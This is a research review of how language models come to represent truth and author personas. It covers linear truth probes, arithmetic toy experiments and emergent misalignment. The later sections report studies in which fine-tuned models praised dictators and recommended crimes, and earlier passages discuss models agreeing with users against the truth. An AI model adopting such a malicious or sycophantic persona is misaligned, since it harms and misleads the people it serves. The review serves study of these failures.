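The idea builds on *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022), which argued that a model predicting text can infer the beliefs and goals of whoever wrote it. Someone who writes that rutabagas are sentient probably holds other odd beliefs, and a model has to anticipate those beliefs to predict their writing well.

Andreas demonstrated this with an invented encyclopaedia. A third of its authors believe one set of propositions, a third believe another set, and the rest believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each of the 10,000 documents lists ten propositions from one unnamed author. Andreas trained a small recurrent network on the documents, then trained a linear probe (a simple classifier) on the network's activations. The probe identified the type of author from the activations at the fifth token with 98% accuracy. Starting the network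 in the average state for the first type of author made its output match that type 89% of the time.

When the network wrote documents freely, 31% fitted the first type of author, 33% the second and 36% only the third. Each type had written a third of the encyclopaedia, so the network kept close to the original shares, although it had learned to tell the authors apart.

Larger models also respond to hints about an author. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) contains 817 questions aimed at popular misconceptions. According to Andreas, about 38% of answers were truthful with an ordinary prompt. That rose to 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", and fell below 20% when it included conspiracy theories. Neither of the last two prompts contained facts that would help with the questions.

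### A probe that sees only the question

Joshi and colleagues used the same benchmark to look for a truthful persona in Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model that Stanford researchers had trained to follow instructions. They recorded Alpaca's activations as it read each question, let it answer by greedy decoding, and had another model judge whether the answer was truthful. They trained linear probes on half the questions and tested them on the other half.

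The best probe predicted whether Alpaca's upcoming answer would be truthful with a weighted F1 score of about 65%. F1 combines how often a classifier's positive predictions are right with what share of the actual positives it finds, and random guessing would score roughly 50% here. The probe did no better than chance while Alpaca was reading the instruction, which was the same for every question, and improved as Alpaca read more of the question. The best accuracy was about 70%, compared with about 61% for always predicting a falsehood, since about 39% of Alpaca's answers were truthful.

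The researchers think the probe detects the question's style or a false assumption in it. "Why is the COVID vaccine so deadly?" sounds like it comes from an unreliable source, while "Are COVID vaccines safe for humans?" doesn't. The probe beat chance in five of the six largest categories, so it wasn't relying on topic alone. It worked better for economics than for stereotypes, which might mean there are several smaller clusters of truthful sources.

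The probe could also be detecting how well Alpaca knows the answer. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained similar probes on trivia questions in six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. These probes also predicted whether a model answered other factual questions correctly, such as which country a city is in, where no famous misconception hints at an unreliable author. In the largest model, the probe ranked a city question that the model got right above one that it got wrong in 88% of such pairs. Questions that models answered with "I don't know" tended to score lowest, which suggests that the probes measure confidence. The probes were close to useless on mathematical word problems.

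Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also trained classifiers on the text of the questions alone, without the answering model's activations. On new trivia questions, these classifiers slightly outperformed the probes for five of the six models, although they usually did worse on other datasets. Joshi and colleagues trained and tested their probe on the same benchmark, so the wording of the questions alone might explain their result. Confidence may be a poor explanation for results on TruthfulQA, where a model can be sure of a popular error, but neither team tested the trivia probes on TruthfulQA.

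### Truthfulness on unrelated questions

Fine-tuning provides better evidence for a general persona. Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned Alpaca on 80% of the TruthfulQA questions, with either true or false answers, and tested it on the other 164. As a control, they fine-tuned it on the same number of questions from TriviaQA or MS MARCO, two ordinary question-answering datasets. They also tested the models on 83 questions from a separate collection of misconceptions.

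| Further training | Truthful on TruthfulQA, model as judge | Truthful on TruthfulQA, human judges | Truthful on other misconceptions, human judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0% | 31.7% | 54.2% |
| True answers | 74.4% | 58.0% | 59.4% |
| False answers | 9.8% | 6.7% | 30.7% |
| TriviaQA | 24.4% | 15.2% | 45.3% |
| MS MARCO | 37.8% | 21.3% | 49.2% |

The training questions contain no facts that answer the test questions. Learning that blood type doesn't affect personality, for example, doesn't help a model judge whether one day's weather reflects the climate. Truthfulness rose even in categories that the researchers left out of training, such as misconceptions. Training on a fifth of the questions worked as well as training on four-fifths, which suggests that training mostly brought out something Alpaca already had. The controls show that practice at answering questions isn't enough to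 make the model more truthful.

In the last column, training on true answers raised truthfulness on the separate collection by only 5 points, well within the margin of error of about 11 points on each figure. Training on false answers lowered it by more than 23. The effect of training on false answers clearly carried over to the separate collection, but the experiment doesn't establish that the effect of training on true answers did.

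### The habit of saying no

A footnote in the paper by Joshi and colleagues points to another explanation. Many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption, and "no" is often the right answer, so a model might learn to contradict the question without becoming more truthful in general. TriviaQA and MS MARCO don't control for this because they lack TruthfulQA's pattern of common misconceptions and corrections.

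In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) measured how well an answer's style predicts whether it is true. They used a version of TruthfulQA with 790 pairs of true and false answers, and trained a simple classifier on six features, including length, hedging and the number of negations. It identified true answers with 68.9% accuracy without seeing the questions. Removing the number of negations reduced this to 62.5%. According to the paper's project page, 25% of true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of false ones.

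Linear probes learn these cues too. Namjoo and colleagues trained probes on the activations of nine models, most of them with less than 4 billion parameters, to separate true answers from false ones. They then wrote 131 new pairs in which the false answer had the negations, hedging and extra length. Five of the nine probes did worse than chance on these pairs. The probe on the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 was right 27% of the time, compared with 63% on questions written without regard to style. Training it on 476 pairs chosen to balance the cues raised its accuracy on the 131 pairs to 45%.

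None of this shows how much of Alpaca's 35-point improvement came from style. A habit of starting with "no" probably can't explain all of it, since only a quarter of true answers open with a negation. Repeating the fine-tuning on the 476 balanced pairs would test this more directly. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could score 79.6% on the multiple-choice version of the benchmark with the question hidden. This better-known flaw doesn't apply here because Alpaca had to write its own answers.

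Alpaca is also a poor model for studying pretraining, because it had already been trained on instructions paired with helpful answers. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reports that further training on the Alpaca data gave a 32-billion-parameter model high honesty scores, although the data served only as a control and was not designed to teach honesty. The difference between truthful and untruthful behaviour in Alpaca may therefore come partly from its instruction training. Fine-tuning a base model in the same way would help separate the effects of pretraining from those of instruction training.

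Even if a shared persona explains the result, it may track formality rather than truth. A model could then mistake a hoax written in the style of a medical journal for the work of a reliable source. Joshi and colleagues leave open which features define the persona, and say it is hard to conclude that models have robustly learned what is truthful without knowing those features. They also note that their definition could cover a model that learned from labels on fact-checking websites. Such a broad definition makes the hypothesis hard to refute with Alpaca alone.

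### An arithmetic world

Joshi and colleagues trained very small, four-layer transformers on invented arithmetic so that they could control which sources resemble one another. Each equation names its source and uses an operator with a "true" and a "false" reading. For one operator, the true reading adds the first digit of $x+4$ to the first digit of $2y$, while the false reading adds the last digit of $2y$ to the first two digits of $x$. If $x=12$ and $y=35$, the true answer is 8 and the false one is 12. Truthful sources use the true reading at least 80% of the time, and untruthful ones use it at most 20% of the time.

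The first experiment used four sources and between 8 and 20 operators. In one condition, two sources were truthful on every operator and two on none. In the other, each source was truthful on a different set of operators, so no truthful cluster existed. The researchers trained a probe on half of the operators to predict whether the model's answer would be true, and tested it on the rest. For every number of operators, the probe did better when there was a truthful cluster.

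A difference in how often true readings appear could, on its own, affect the F1 scores in that comparison. True readings make up at most about 30% of the equations when no two sources are truthful on the same operator, compared with about 50% in the other condition.

The second experiment avoids that problem. Sources A, B and C used all four operators in training, but D, E, F and G used only the first three. The researchers then tested what the model predicted when D to G used the fourth. In this table, T means that a source is usually truthful on an operator and F that it usually isn't:

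| Source | Operators 1–4, with a truthful cluster | Operators 1–4, without one |
|---|---|---|
| A | T T T T | T T F F |
| B | T T T T | F F T T |
| C | F F F F | F T F T |
| D | F F F ? | F F F ? |
| E | F F T ? | F F T ? |
| F | F T T ? | F T T ? |
| G | T T T ? | T T T ? |

With a truthful cluster, the probability of the true answer on the fourth operator rose from D to G. The model extended G's truthfulness and D's untruthfulness to an operator that neither had used in the training data. Two of the three sources that did use it were truthful in both conditions, so frequency alone would have favoured the true reading for D as well.

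Without the cluster, there was no consistent pattern, and the model tended to give G the false reading. Joshi and colleagues explain that G most resembles A, which is truthful on the first two operators but not on the fourth. The model seems to predict a source's answers from sources that gave similar answers, as a film recommender predicts one person's taste from people who liked the same films. Its predictions can look like they come from a concept of truth when the sources that agree with one another also happen to be right.

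The researchers also tested how the model reaches its answer by training probes on the activations at the equals sign to predict the first digit where the true and false answers differ. On the fourth operator, the probes recovered the true answer's digit 92–100% of the time and the false answer's digit 79–96% of the time. Control probes for unrelated operators reached at most 48%. The model therefore appears to compute both answers, whichever kind of source it is imitating, and then output one. If large models do the same, this could explain why a small amount of fine-tuning was enough to change Alpaca's behaviour, since training would need to change only which answer the model outputs.

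### Personas and truth inside larger models

A model might imitate a persona without changing what it represents as true. Sturgeon, Africa and Black tested this in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), using ten historical figures, such as Darwin, and five generic characters from past eras. The researchers wrote false statements that each persona would have accepted, such as the claim that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves. A linear probe placed these statements on a scale where 0 was the average for false statements and 1 was the average for true ones.

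Fine-tuning the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 on 300 answers in character made it adopt the persona's identity 98% of the time, but moved these false statements only 0.05 towards the true end. When a challenger said that many experts disagreed, the model defended the persona's false beliefs only 14% of the time, compared with 65% for true claims from the persona's era. A more intensive form of character training moved the false statements by 0.12, and the model then defended them 62% of the time. Fine-tuning on narrow harmful data moved its false statements by 0.28.

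If a model separated true from false only by inferring whom it was imitating, a convincing Darwin should have shifted the probe's output much more. The result better fits the arithmetic model, where both answers are available and the persona determines which one the model gives. Sturgeon and colleagues caution that such probes may measure how likely or coherent a statement is. They also imposed their personas after pretraining, while Joshi and colleagues address how pretraining produces personas.

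The persona hypothesis also requires one representation of truthfulness to work across subjects. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) found partial support for this in Llama 3.3. Probes trained on one of five kinds of truth, such as definitions or empirical facts, worked well on the others. These probes did little better than chance at detecting when the model changed its answer to agree with a user, but a probe trained on all the kinds of data together could detect this too.

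However, moving the activations in this general direction made the model slightly less confident in correct answers relative to incorrect ones, while directions specific to one subject made it more confident. A truthful persona should control what the model writes, and this general direction doesn't seem to. Ying and colleagues also found that base models represented agreeing with users more like other kinds of untruth than chat models did. Later training changed how the models represented truth, which is another reason for caution about results from Alpaca.

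Probes become worse at separating true statements from false ones as the statements become less like a model's training text. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found this in ten models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, they added typos to statements, rearranged them into the word order of the *Star Wars* character Yoda, and translated them into French and Spanish. The effect could be because models recognise truthful personas by their usual style, or because they understand unusual sentences less well.

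*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) does not provide strong evidence for an untruthful persona shared across subjects. The researchers trained five models of 1.4 to 9 billion parameters to give wrong answers. In four of the models, probes that had learned to separate the honest and dishonest conditions on TruthfulQA also did so almost perfectly on general exam questions. This could mean that dishonesty spread across subjects, but the researchers acknowledge that the probes may have detected traces of the fine-tuning itself.

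### Does the truthful persona get extra weight?

A model can represent a truthful persona without giving it more weight than its share of the training text. In the earlier footnote example, the ideal model gave the correct answer a probability of 0.9 after a footnoted passage and 0.1 after one without footnotes, but the average was still one half, the correct answer's frequency. A truthful persona could still make a model more truthful than its training data if people's prompts resemble reliable text more than the average web page does.

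None of the experiments by Joshi and colleagues compares the probability of true answers with their frequency in pretraining. Fine-tuning could make Alpaca much more or much less truthful on TruthfulQA, but because it gave the model new data, it can't show which persona pretraining had favoured. In the arithmetic experiment, the researchers chose at random which reading to call true and made both equally hard to learn, so swapping the labels would leave the model's task unchanged. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves open whether true answers are simpler to model in real text.

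Gradient agreement might give truthful sources extra weight. If they agree with one another more than untruthful sources do, a small or briefly trained model might learn their persona first. But conspiracy sites also share a style and many beliefs. An experiment could keep the clusters of truthful and untruthful sources the same size, vary how much the sources within each cluster agree, and check whether the model gives the true answer a higher probability than its frequency in the data.

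## How could prediction alone teach a model to separate true from false?

The persona hypothesis works only if reliable sources share something a model can recognise, such as a formal style. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) proposes a version that doesn't require this. Its Truth Co-occurrence Hypothesis is that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. If that is right, recognising that one statement is false helps a model predict the next. For example, someone who has just written that the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most people to add that the Earth is flat.

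The hypothesis would explain why a linear probe can separate true statements from false ones in many language models. The probe's weights define a truth direction in activation space, and true statements lie further along it than false ones. Pretraining uses no truth labels, so if this direction already exists in base models, predicting text must have produced it.

### What the model saves by checking

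Suppose every training text answers two questions, such as what France's capital is and what nationality Churchill was. With probability $\rho$, both answers are correct. Otherwise, each is chosen at random from $|A|$ possible answers.

Consider a model that has memorised the correct answers but ignores the first fact when it predicts the second. Its best strategy is to give the correct answer a probability of about $\rho$ and spread the rest over the whole list. If the list is long, its average loss on the second answer is

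$$L_{\text{ignore}}\approx-\rho\log_2\rho-(1-\rho)\log_2\frac{1-\rho}{|A|}.$$

A model that checks the first fact against its memory knows which kind of text it is reading. If the text is true, it can predict the second answer with certainty, at no cost. If the text is random, the second answer takes $\log_2|A|$ bits. The average is

$$L_{\text{check}}\approx(1-\rho)\log_2|A|.$$

The difference is the binary entropy of $\rho$,

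$$L_{\text{ignore}}-L_{\text{check}}\approx-\rho\log_2\rho-(1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho),$$

and the length of the list drops out. Checking saves 1 bit per text when half of the texts are true, 0.47 bits when 90% are, and 0.08 bits when 99% are. In the last case, about four-fifths of the saving comes from the rare false texts, each of which costs the model that doesn't check an extra 6.6 bits.

The model that checks still matches frequencies, because the correct answer's average probability over all texts remains $\rho$. The hypothesis therefore explains how a model could learn to distinguish true statements from false ones, but not why it would favour the true ones.

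### How one layer can do the check

Ravfogel and colleagues studied a transformer small enough to read directly. It has one layer, which averages contributions from all the words so far. Each word has an input slot, which records that the word is present, and an output slot, which holds votes for it as the next word. After training, the words contribute as follows:

- A subject adds votes for its correct answer and subtracts from its own input slot. "France" adds votes for "Paris" and subtracts from the slot for "France".
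- An answer does the reverse. "Paris" adds to the slot for "France" and subtracts votes for "Paris".

If the text pairs France with Paris, the contributions cancel. If it pairs France with Rome, four terms remain: a negative amount for France, a positive one for Italy, votes for Paris and votes against Rome. With strength $\alpha$ for the input slots and $\beta$ for the votes, the squared length of the remainder is 0 after a match and $2\alpha^2+2\beta^2$ after a mismatch.

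The network then rescales the whole vector to a fixed length, a standard step in transformers called layer normalisation. By this point, the second subject has added a component that favours its own correct answer. In a true text, this component makes up much of a short vector, so it remains large after rescaling. In a false text, the vector also contains the leftovers, so the component ends up smaller and the model is less confident.

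This example uses a model with 20 subjects in which every contribution has a strength of 1 after averaging. It leaves out the votes that depend only on a word's position. With the scaling that Ravfogel and colleagues use, the correct second answer gets a probability of 0.94 after a true first fact and 0.35 after a false one. The correction is crude, since 0.35 is still well above the 5% chance that a random answer would be correct.

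Rescaling also creates the truth direction. Before rescaling, the leftovers point in different directions for different false statements, and Ravfogel and colleagues prove that no linear probe can, in general, separate true from false at this stage. But every vector also contains a marker for the word's position, which starts at the same size in all texts. In the example, rescaling shrinks this marker from 1 to 0.71 in true texts and to 0.41 in false ones, so a probe can tell whether the first fact is true from the marker's size alone.

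They also prove that, in a simplified version of the model, three large steps of gradient descent are enough to build roughly this pattern. It forms even if the training data contains no false texts. The truth signal must then be a by-product of how the network stores facts, since co-occurrence can't be the cause when there are no falsehoods to predict. However, when the network could also learn which words to attend to, it ignored the first fact if every text was true, and the signal didn't appear. The signal reappeared when just one text in a thousand was false.

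### Memory first, then truth

In the main experiment, Ravfogel and colleagues trained all the parameters of a one-layer network on 512 subjects, with 99% of the texts true. The network memorised the correct answers within about 1,000 batches of 128 texts, and then gave them a probability near 1 even after a false first fact. After about 7,500 batches, a linear probe abruptly began to separate true texts from false ones, and at roughly the same time the network began to lower the correct answer's probability in false texts. By then it had trained on about a million texts, some 10,000 of them false.

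It makes sense that the network memorizes facts before it learns to separate true from false, because it can't check a statement against facts it hasn't memorized, and checking reduces the prediction loss by only 0.08 bits per text. Increasing the share of true texts delayed this second phase, and it also makes the reduction in loss even smaller. The narrowest networks, with 32 dimensions, never learned to separate true from false.

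The same two phases appeared in more ordinary transformers with two to nine layers, trained on real sentences from CounterFact, a collection of simple factual claims. Ravfogel and colleagues made false versions by swapping in another answer of the same type, then paired true sentences with true ones and false sentences with false ones. By the end of training, a probe separated true from false sentences almost perfectly. The effect therefore doesn't depend on the stripped-down network, but it may still not arise from ordinary text, because the researchers built the co-occurrence into the data. They also trained each model on only one kind of fact, such as where people work, so it remains unclear whether the signal carries over to other kinds.

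For a model trained on ordinary text, they turned to saved versions of Pythia, with 6.9 billion parameters. They gave it CounterFact sentences after a context that was either all true or all false:

| Training step | Facts completed correctly | Probe ranks a true context above a false one | Extra uncertainty (entropy) after a false context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 47% | 0.01 |
| 3,000 | 24% | 59% | 0.22 |
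| 10,000 | 55% | 67% | 0.29 |
| 60,000 | 77% | 80% | 0.42 |
| 143,000 | 88% | 83% | 0.52 |

Ravfogel and colleagues see a slower version of the two phases here, but the three measures mostly rise together. By step 3,000, the extra uncertainty had reached 42% of its final value, while the number of facts completed had reached 28%. They suggest that the phases overlap because a real model keeps meeting new facts. That is plausible, but if so, we can't tell from these figures whether memory has to come first. They also found no evidence that normalisation creates the truth signal in Pythia, where the signal builds up gradually over many layers. The one-layer mechanism therefore shows that such a signal can arise, but large models may well produce theirs in another way.

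The evidence for the prediction about behaviour was stronger. Ravfogel and colleagues asked the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 to complete sentences about which language a person speaks. The correct answer was 4.55 times less probable after two false sentences than after two true ones. Some of that gap may exist because the true sentences made the correct answer more probable. Moving the model's activations along the truth direction tended to raise the correct answer's probability, even after false sentences, so the direction seems to affect what the model predicts.

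### Do false statements cluster in real text?

The hypothesis also makes a claim about the training data, but the evidence for that claim is much weaker. Ravfogel and colleagues used MAVEN-Fact, a dataset in which annotators labelled events mentioned in articles by whether they happened. They kept 71,274 mentions with a definite label, from 2,913 articles, and treated 2.09% as "certain-false". Two mentions from the same article were both certain-false 0.09% of the time, about twice the 0.044% expected by chance.

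However, the label doesn't mean that the article says something false. *MAVEN-Fact* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2024) applies it to events that certainly did not or will not happen, and annotators were told to judge this from the text alone. In one example, a train driver applied the brakes "but was unable to stop in time". The event "stop" gets the label because the driver didn't stop, even though the sentence may be accurate. Conversely, if a hoax stated flatly that an invented battle took place, the battle would count as certain-true.

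The analysis shows that reports of things that didn't happen tend to appear in the same articles, as we would expect of articles about accidents or failed negotiations. Some of this clustering may come from the annotation rules. Under one rule, if an event certainly didn't happen, the events that were preconditions for it get the same label.

Even if the label did mark false statements, they would cluster only weakly within articles. The chance that a mention is certain-false rises from about 2% to about 4% when another mention from the same article is certain-false. Knowing one mention's status would reduce the uncertainty about another's by roughly 0.0003 bits, about five hundred times less than if they always matched, as they do in the synthetic texts. A model could combine many such weak clues across a long article, but the pressure to learn a truth signal would still be far lower than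 in the experiments.

Even so, false statements may well cluster on the web, because conspiracy sites and careless content farms produce many of them. Testing this would require fact-checkers to label claims in a sample of ordinary web pages, including pages that look alike but differ in accuracy.

### Truth or familiarity

"True" also has a special meaning in the one-layer model. Ravfogel and colleagues use it for the answer that appears most often with a subject in the training data. If most texts gave Toronto as Canada's capital, the network would store Toronto, and a text that correctly said Ottawa would produce the leftovers that mark a falsehood.

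Their false answers are also random, so this setup represents falsehoods that don't agree with each other. Suppose instead that all the false texts give the same false answer about each subject. Working out which kind of text it is reading would improve the model's predictions exactly as much as before. But if the two kinds were equally common, nothing in the data would show which one was true, as with Krestnikov's single false rule.

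In some layers of larger models, truth directions also seem to track what texts usually say. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" in four chat models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. In layers 4–10 of the 32-layer Llama 3.1, the probes classified such statements almost perfectly but reversed the labels of negated ones, marking "The city of Paris is not in Australia" as false. A check of whether a city and a country belong together, like the one in the one-layer model, would make the same mistake. By the middle layers, the same kind of probe handled negation correctly, so the model computes something closer to truth later on.

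The probes that Ying and colleagues trained on real-world facts also worked on statements about fiction, such as "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor". This is another hint that probes detect agreement with the training text, although the model could also be treating the sentence as a claim about a novel. *Believe It or Not* (2025) reports that standard probes also classify many false claims as true after a model has trained on documents asserting them.

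Other results are hard to explain by familiarity alone. Poulis and colleagues found that a probe trained only on one-step sums, such as 37 + 15 = 52, ranked true statements about cities above false ones in 96% of pairs. Few texts contain any particular sum, so the probe must have picked up something more general than how often a statement appears. Sturgeon and colleagues compared false statements that a historical figure would have believed with false statements on the same topics that the figure would have rejected. A truth probe gave the two groups similar scores, even while a 70-billion-parameter model was playing the figure. Wide acceptance in the past evidently doesn't lead the model to represent a statement as true, perhaps because modern texts often mention such beliefs to correct them.

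The general signal has clear limits, though. In experiments by Poulis and colleagues, probes trained on simple facts did much worse when the model had to count how many of five cities were in a country, and probes trained on two-step sums did little better than chance on three-step ones. Asking the model whether a statement was correct also changed the truth direction, in some cases to one almost unrelated to the original. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found no consistent truth direction in some models, and reports that whether a model has one is closely related to its capability.

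A probe may also label a statement true or false when the model itself has no judgment about it. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that a probe with only two categories must label every statement true or false, even statements about things absent from the training data. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) argues that such probes measure what the model takes to be true, which can differ from what is true, and finds that their output predicts whether a model will retract a wrong answer.

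The truth direction seems to come from pretraining. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found very similar truth directions in base models and the chat models built from them. This fits Ying and colleagues' finding that later training mainly changed how models represent agreeing with a user.

But what pretraining teaches may be less stable than the two-phase account suggests. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested saved versions of OLMo 3, with up to 32 billion parameters. They showed the model labeled examples of obvious truths and falsehoods, then asked it to judge common misconceptions and true claims that sound wrong, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. A model that judges by what sounds true will do badly on these claims.

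The models kept switching between judging by truth and judging by plausibility. More than two trillion tokens into training, accuracy on another test in the same study fell from 81% to 0% and returned to 82% within 40 billion tokens. Scores on standard benchmarks stayed stable throughout. Wen and colleagues suggest that general and shallow methods compete for the network's limited capacity, and that the most recent data determines which prevails. Their test measured the models' answers, not their activations, so the truth direction may have been steadier.

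Conversations test more directly whether a model tracks one truth signal for a whole text. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) replayed a conversation to the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3. In the conversation, a chatbot makes increasingly wild claims about chakras and finally calls itself a god. Afterwards, the model's activations placed false answers to questions about chakras on the true side of the factuality direction and correct ones on the false side. Its accuracy on those questions fell from 78% to zero. The 12-billion-parameter version changed less, and the 4-billion-parameter version hardly changed at all.

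Gemma's representation of basic science facts stayed roughly the same, and its accuracy on general questions fell only from 99% to 95%. If the model had simply concluded that the text was unreliable, it should have become less sure of everything. The result fits better with a model that infers what this particular speaker would say about chakras than with one that keeps a single running judgement of whether the text is true. The test on Llama 3 couldn't have distinguished between the two, because its false sentences and final question were about the same kind of fact.

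## Is a whole character easier to learn than an isolated behaviour?

A reader can describe an author's habits one at a time or say what kind of person the author is. If someone writes careless code and recommends dangerous diets, the word "reckless" describes both habits and lets the reader predict what that person would say about seat belts. If training favours descriptions of whole characters, a model that learns one bad habit should also pick up others that usually go with it, even if no training text shows them.

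Something similar happens in fine-tuning. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The models then praised dictators and recommended crimes in reply to questions unrelated to code. The researchers called this spread from a narrow fault to general bad behaviour "emergent misalignment". *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model with 32 billion parameters. It did not appear when the training code was secure, or when the requests presented the insecure code as teaching material.

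The fine-tuning loss depends only on the coding answers. A model that wrote insecure code but otherwise behaved as before would fit them just as well, so the loss alone can't explain why the fault spreads to other behaviour.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect at OpenAI in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They also produced it by training models on bad advice in eight fields, including health, car maintenance and mathematics, and by using reinforcement learning to reward o3-mini, a reasoning model, for wrong answers. A reward is a single number and carries much less information than a written answer, so they suspect that training draws on something the model already represents.

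Some of the misalignment may instead come from fine-tuning damaging earlier safety training. It can't all come from that, because Wang and colleagues found about as much misalignment after fine-tuning a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 32-billion-parameter models on chemistry answers from a public forum. The most downvoted answers caused more broad misalignment than the most upvoted ones, but even the upvoted answers caused some, though they give little sign of a malicious author.

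The effect is also less general than the first results suggested. As Nadaf notes in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), Betley and colleagues saw bad answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions but only 6% of the time on a wider set of 48. In a later replication attempt, the effect appeared consistently in only 2 of 12 open models.

### The narrow solution has to be forced

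Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues (2026) compared two solutions a model can learn from the same bad advice, a general one in which it behaves badly everywhere and a narrow one in which it does so only on the training topic. The same group had earlier produced emergent misalignment in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters. One 14-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers 40% of the time but was almost always coherent.

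Ordinary fine-tuning led to the general solution. Keeping the fault narrow took an extra term in the loss,

$$L=L_{\text{cross-entropy}}+\lambda D_{\text{KL}},$$

where $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the model's predictions have moved from those of the original model, and $\lambda$ sets the price of moving. According to Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, the comparison showed that the general solution needs a smaller change to the weights and is more stable. With the penalty gone, a little more training was enough for the bad behaviour to spread.

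Gradient descent more easily finds a solution that is close to the original weights and stable under small disturbances. Training starts from the original weights, so it tends to reach a nearby solution before a distant one. A stable solution occupies a larger region of the possible weight settings, so training is more likely to reach it and stay there. Such a solution also takes fewer bits to describe, because a small change needs fewer digits and a stable one still works after rounding.

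Zhang and colleagues looked for a narrow solution without a penalty. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, varying how the step size changed during training. No run behaved meaningfully better on other topics while fitting the advice at least as well. But the runs may all have reached similar solutions, so this doesn't show that a narrow solution is rare.

Mixing in the right data can also keep a fault narrow. Kaczér and colleagues added ordinary question-and-answer pairs to the bad examples, choosing pairs that misaligned models predicted much worse than the original model did. The fine-tuned models learned the narrow fault and mostly behaved well elsewhere. In their tests, the penalty also prevented broad misalignment, but it stopped the models from learning the narrow fault. Other researchers disagree about how well mixing in harmless data works.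 *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* traces much of the disagreement to the standard test, whose results change substantially with the length of its prompts.

### A villain among the features

Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find out what fine-tuning changes inside GPT-4o. This tool breaks a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They trained it on pretraining text and compared the features before and after fine-tuning on bad advice. They then tested the features that had become more active by steering, which means adding a feature's direction to the activations, or subtracting it, while the model writes.

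The most influential feature is called the "toxic persona" because it responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. It became more active even when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, although tests still found no misalignment at that level.

Their explanation is that pretraining teaches the model many personas, some of them malicious. Strengthening a malicious persona lowers the loss by making the bad answers in the fine-tuning data more probable, but it also makes the persona's other behaviours more likely.

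Different datasets activated different mixtures of features, so the model does not simply adopt one villain. Six of the other nine most influential features relate to sarcasm or something close to it. The toxic persona increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, while one of the sarcasm features did increase factual errors. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found a similar mixture in four open models. They searched a million web documents for text that activates the influential features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

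These studies identified the features by comparing a model before and after it became misaligned. Nadaf instead looked for a persona in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model before any harmful fine-tuning. The model read the same answer twice, once after a prompt that described the speaker as reckless and once after one that described the speaker as cautious. Since the answer was identical, any difference in the activations had to come from the description. The directions obtained from these differences overlapped substantially across four unrelated subjects.

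Nadaf then removed these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning on bad advice. Broadly misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, whereas removing the same number of random directions left them at 27.5%. Adding these directions to the original model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. But removing them also stopped the model from learning the bad advice, so the experiment can't show that a narrow fault is learnable without the broad one. The removal may have taken away the model's ability to portray any bad character.

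### Training as evidence about the speaker

In *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic give a general version of this account. They propose that later training selects and refines one of the personas from pretraining, which they call the Assistant. To predict the effect of a training example, they ask what sort of character would give that answer to that prompt. Training on the example should make the Assistant more like that character.

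Suppose one speaker in a hundred is malicious, and malicious speakers put a security hole in half of their answers, while ordinary speakers do so by accident in 1% of theirs. One insecure answer then raises the probability that the speaker is malicious from 1% to 34%, and a second raises it to 96%. If the user asked for insecure code to show to a class, both kinds of speaker would supply it, so the probability stays at 1%. This would explain why the teaching version of the data did so little harm.

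The account also covers cases that involve no malice. Models fine-tuned to use archaic bird names also stated that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the late nineteenth century. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) argues for a similar view on the grounds that the misbehaviour is coherent and persistent, unlike a collection of separate errors. According to Nadaf's summary, its experiments found that training on answers written in character had wider effects on behaviour than training on answers that were merely wrong.

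Nadaf's own test of the educational version gave a mixed result. The first training step on insecure code pushed the model towards misaligned answers on unrelated questions only about 7% more strongly than the first step on identical code with an educational framing. After 375 steps, the models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8–5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5–8.0% for those trained on the educational version, which is the reverse of what the account predicts.

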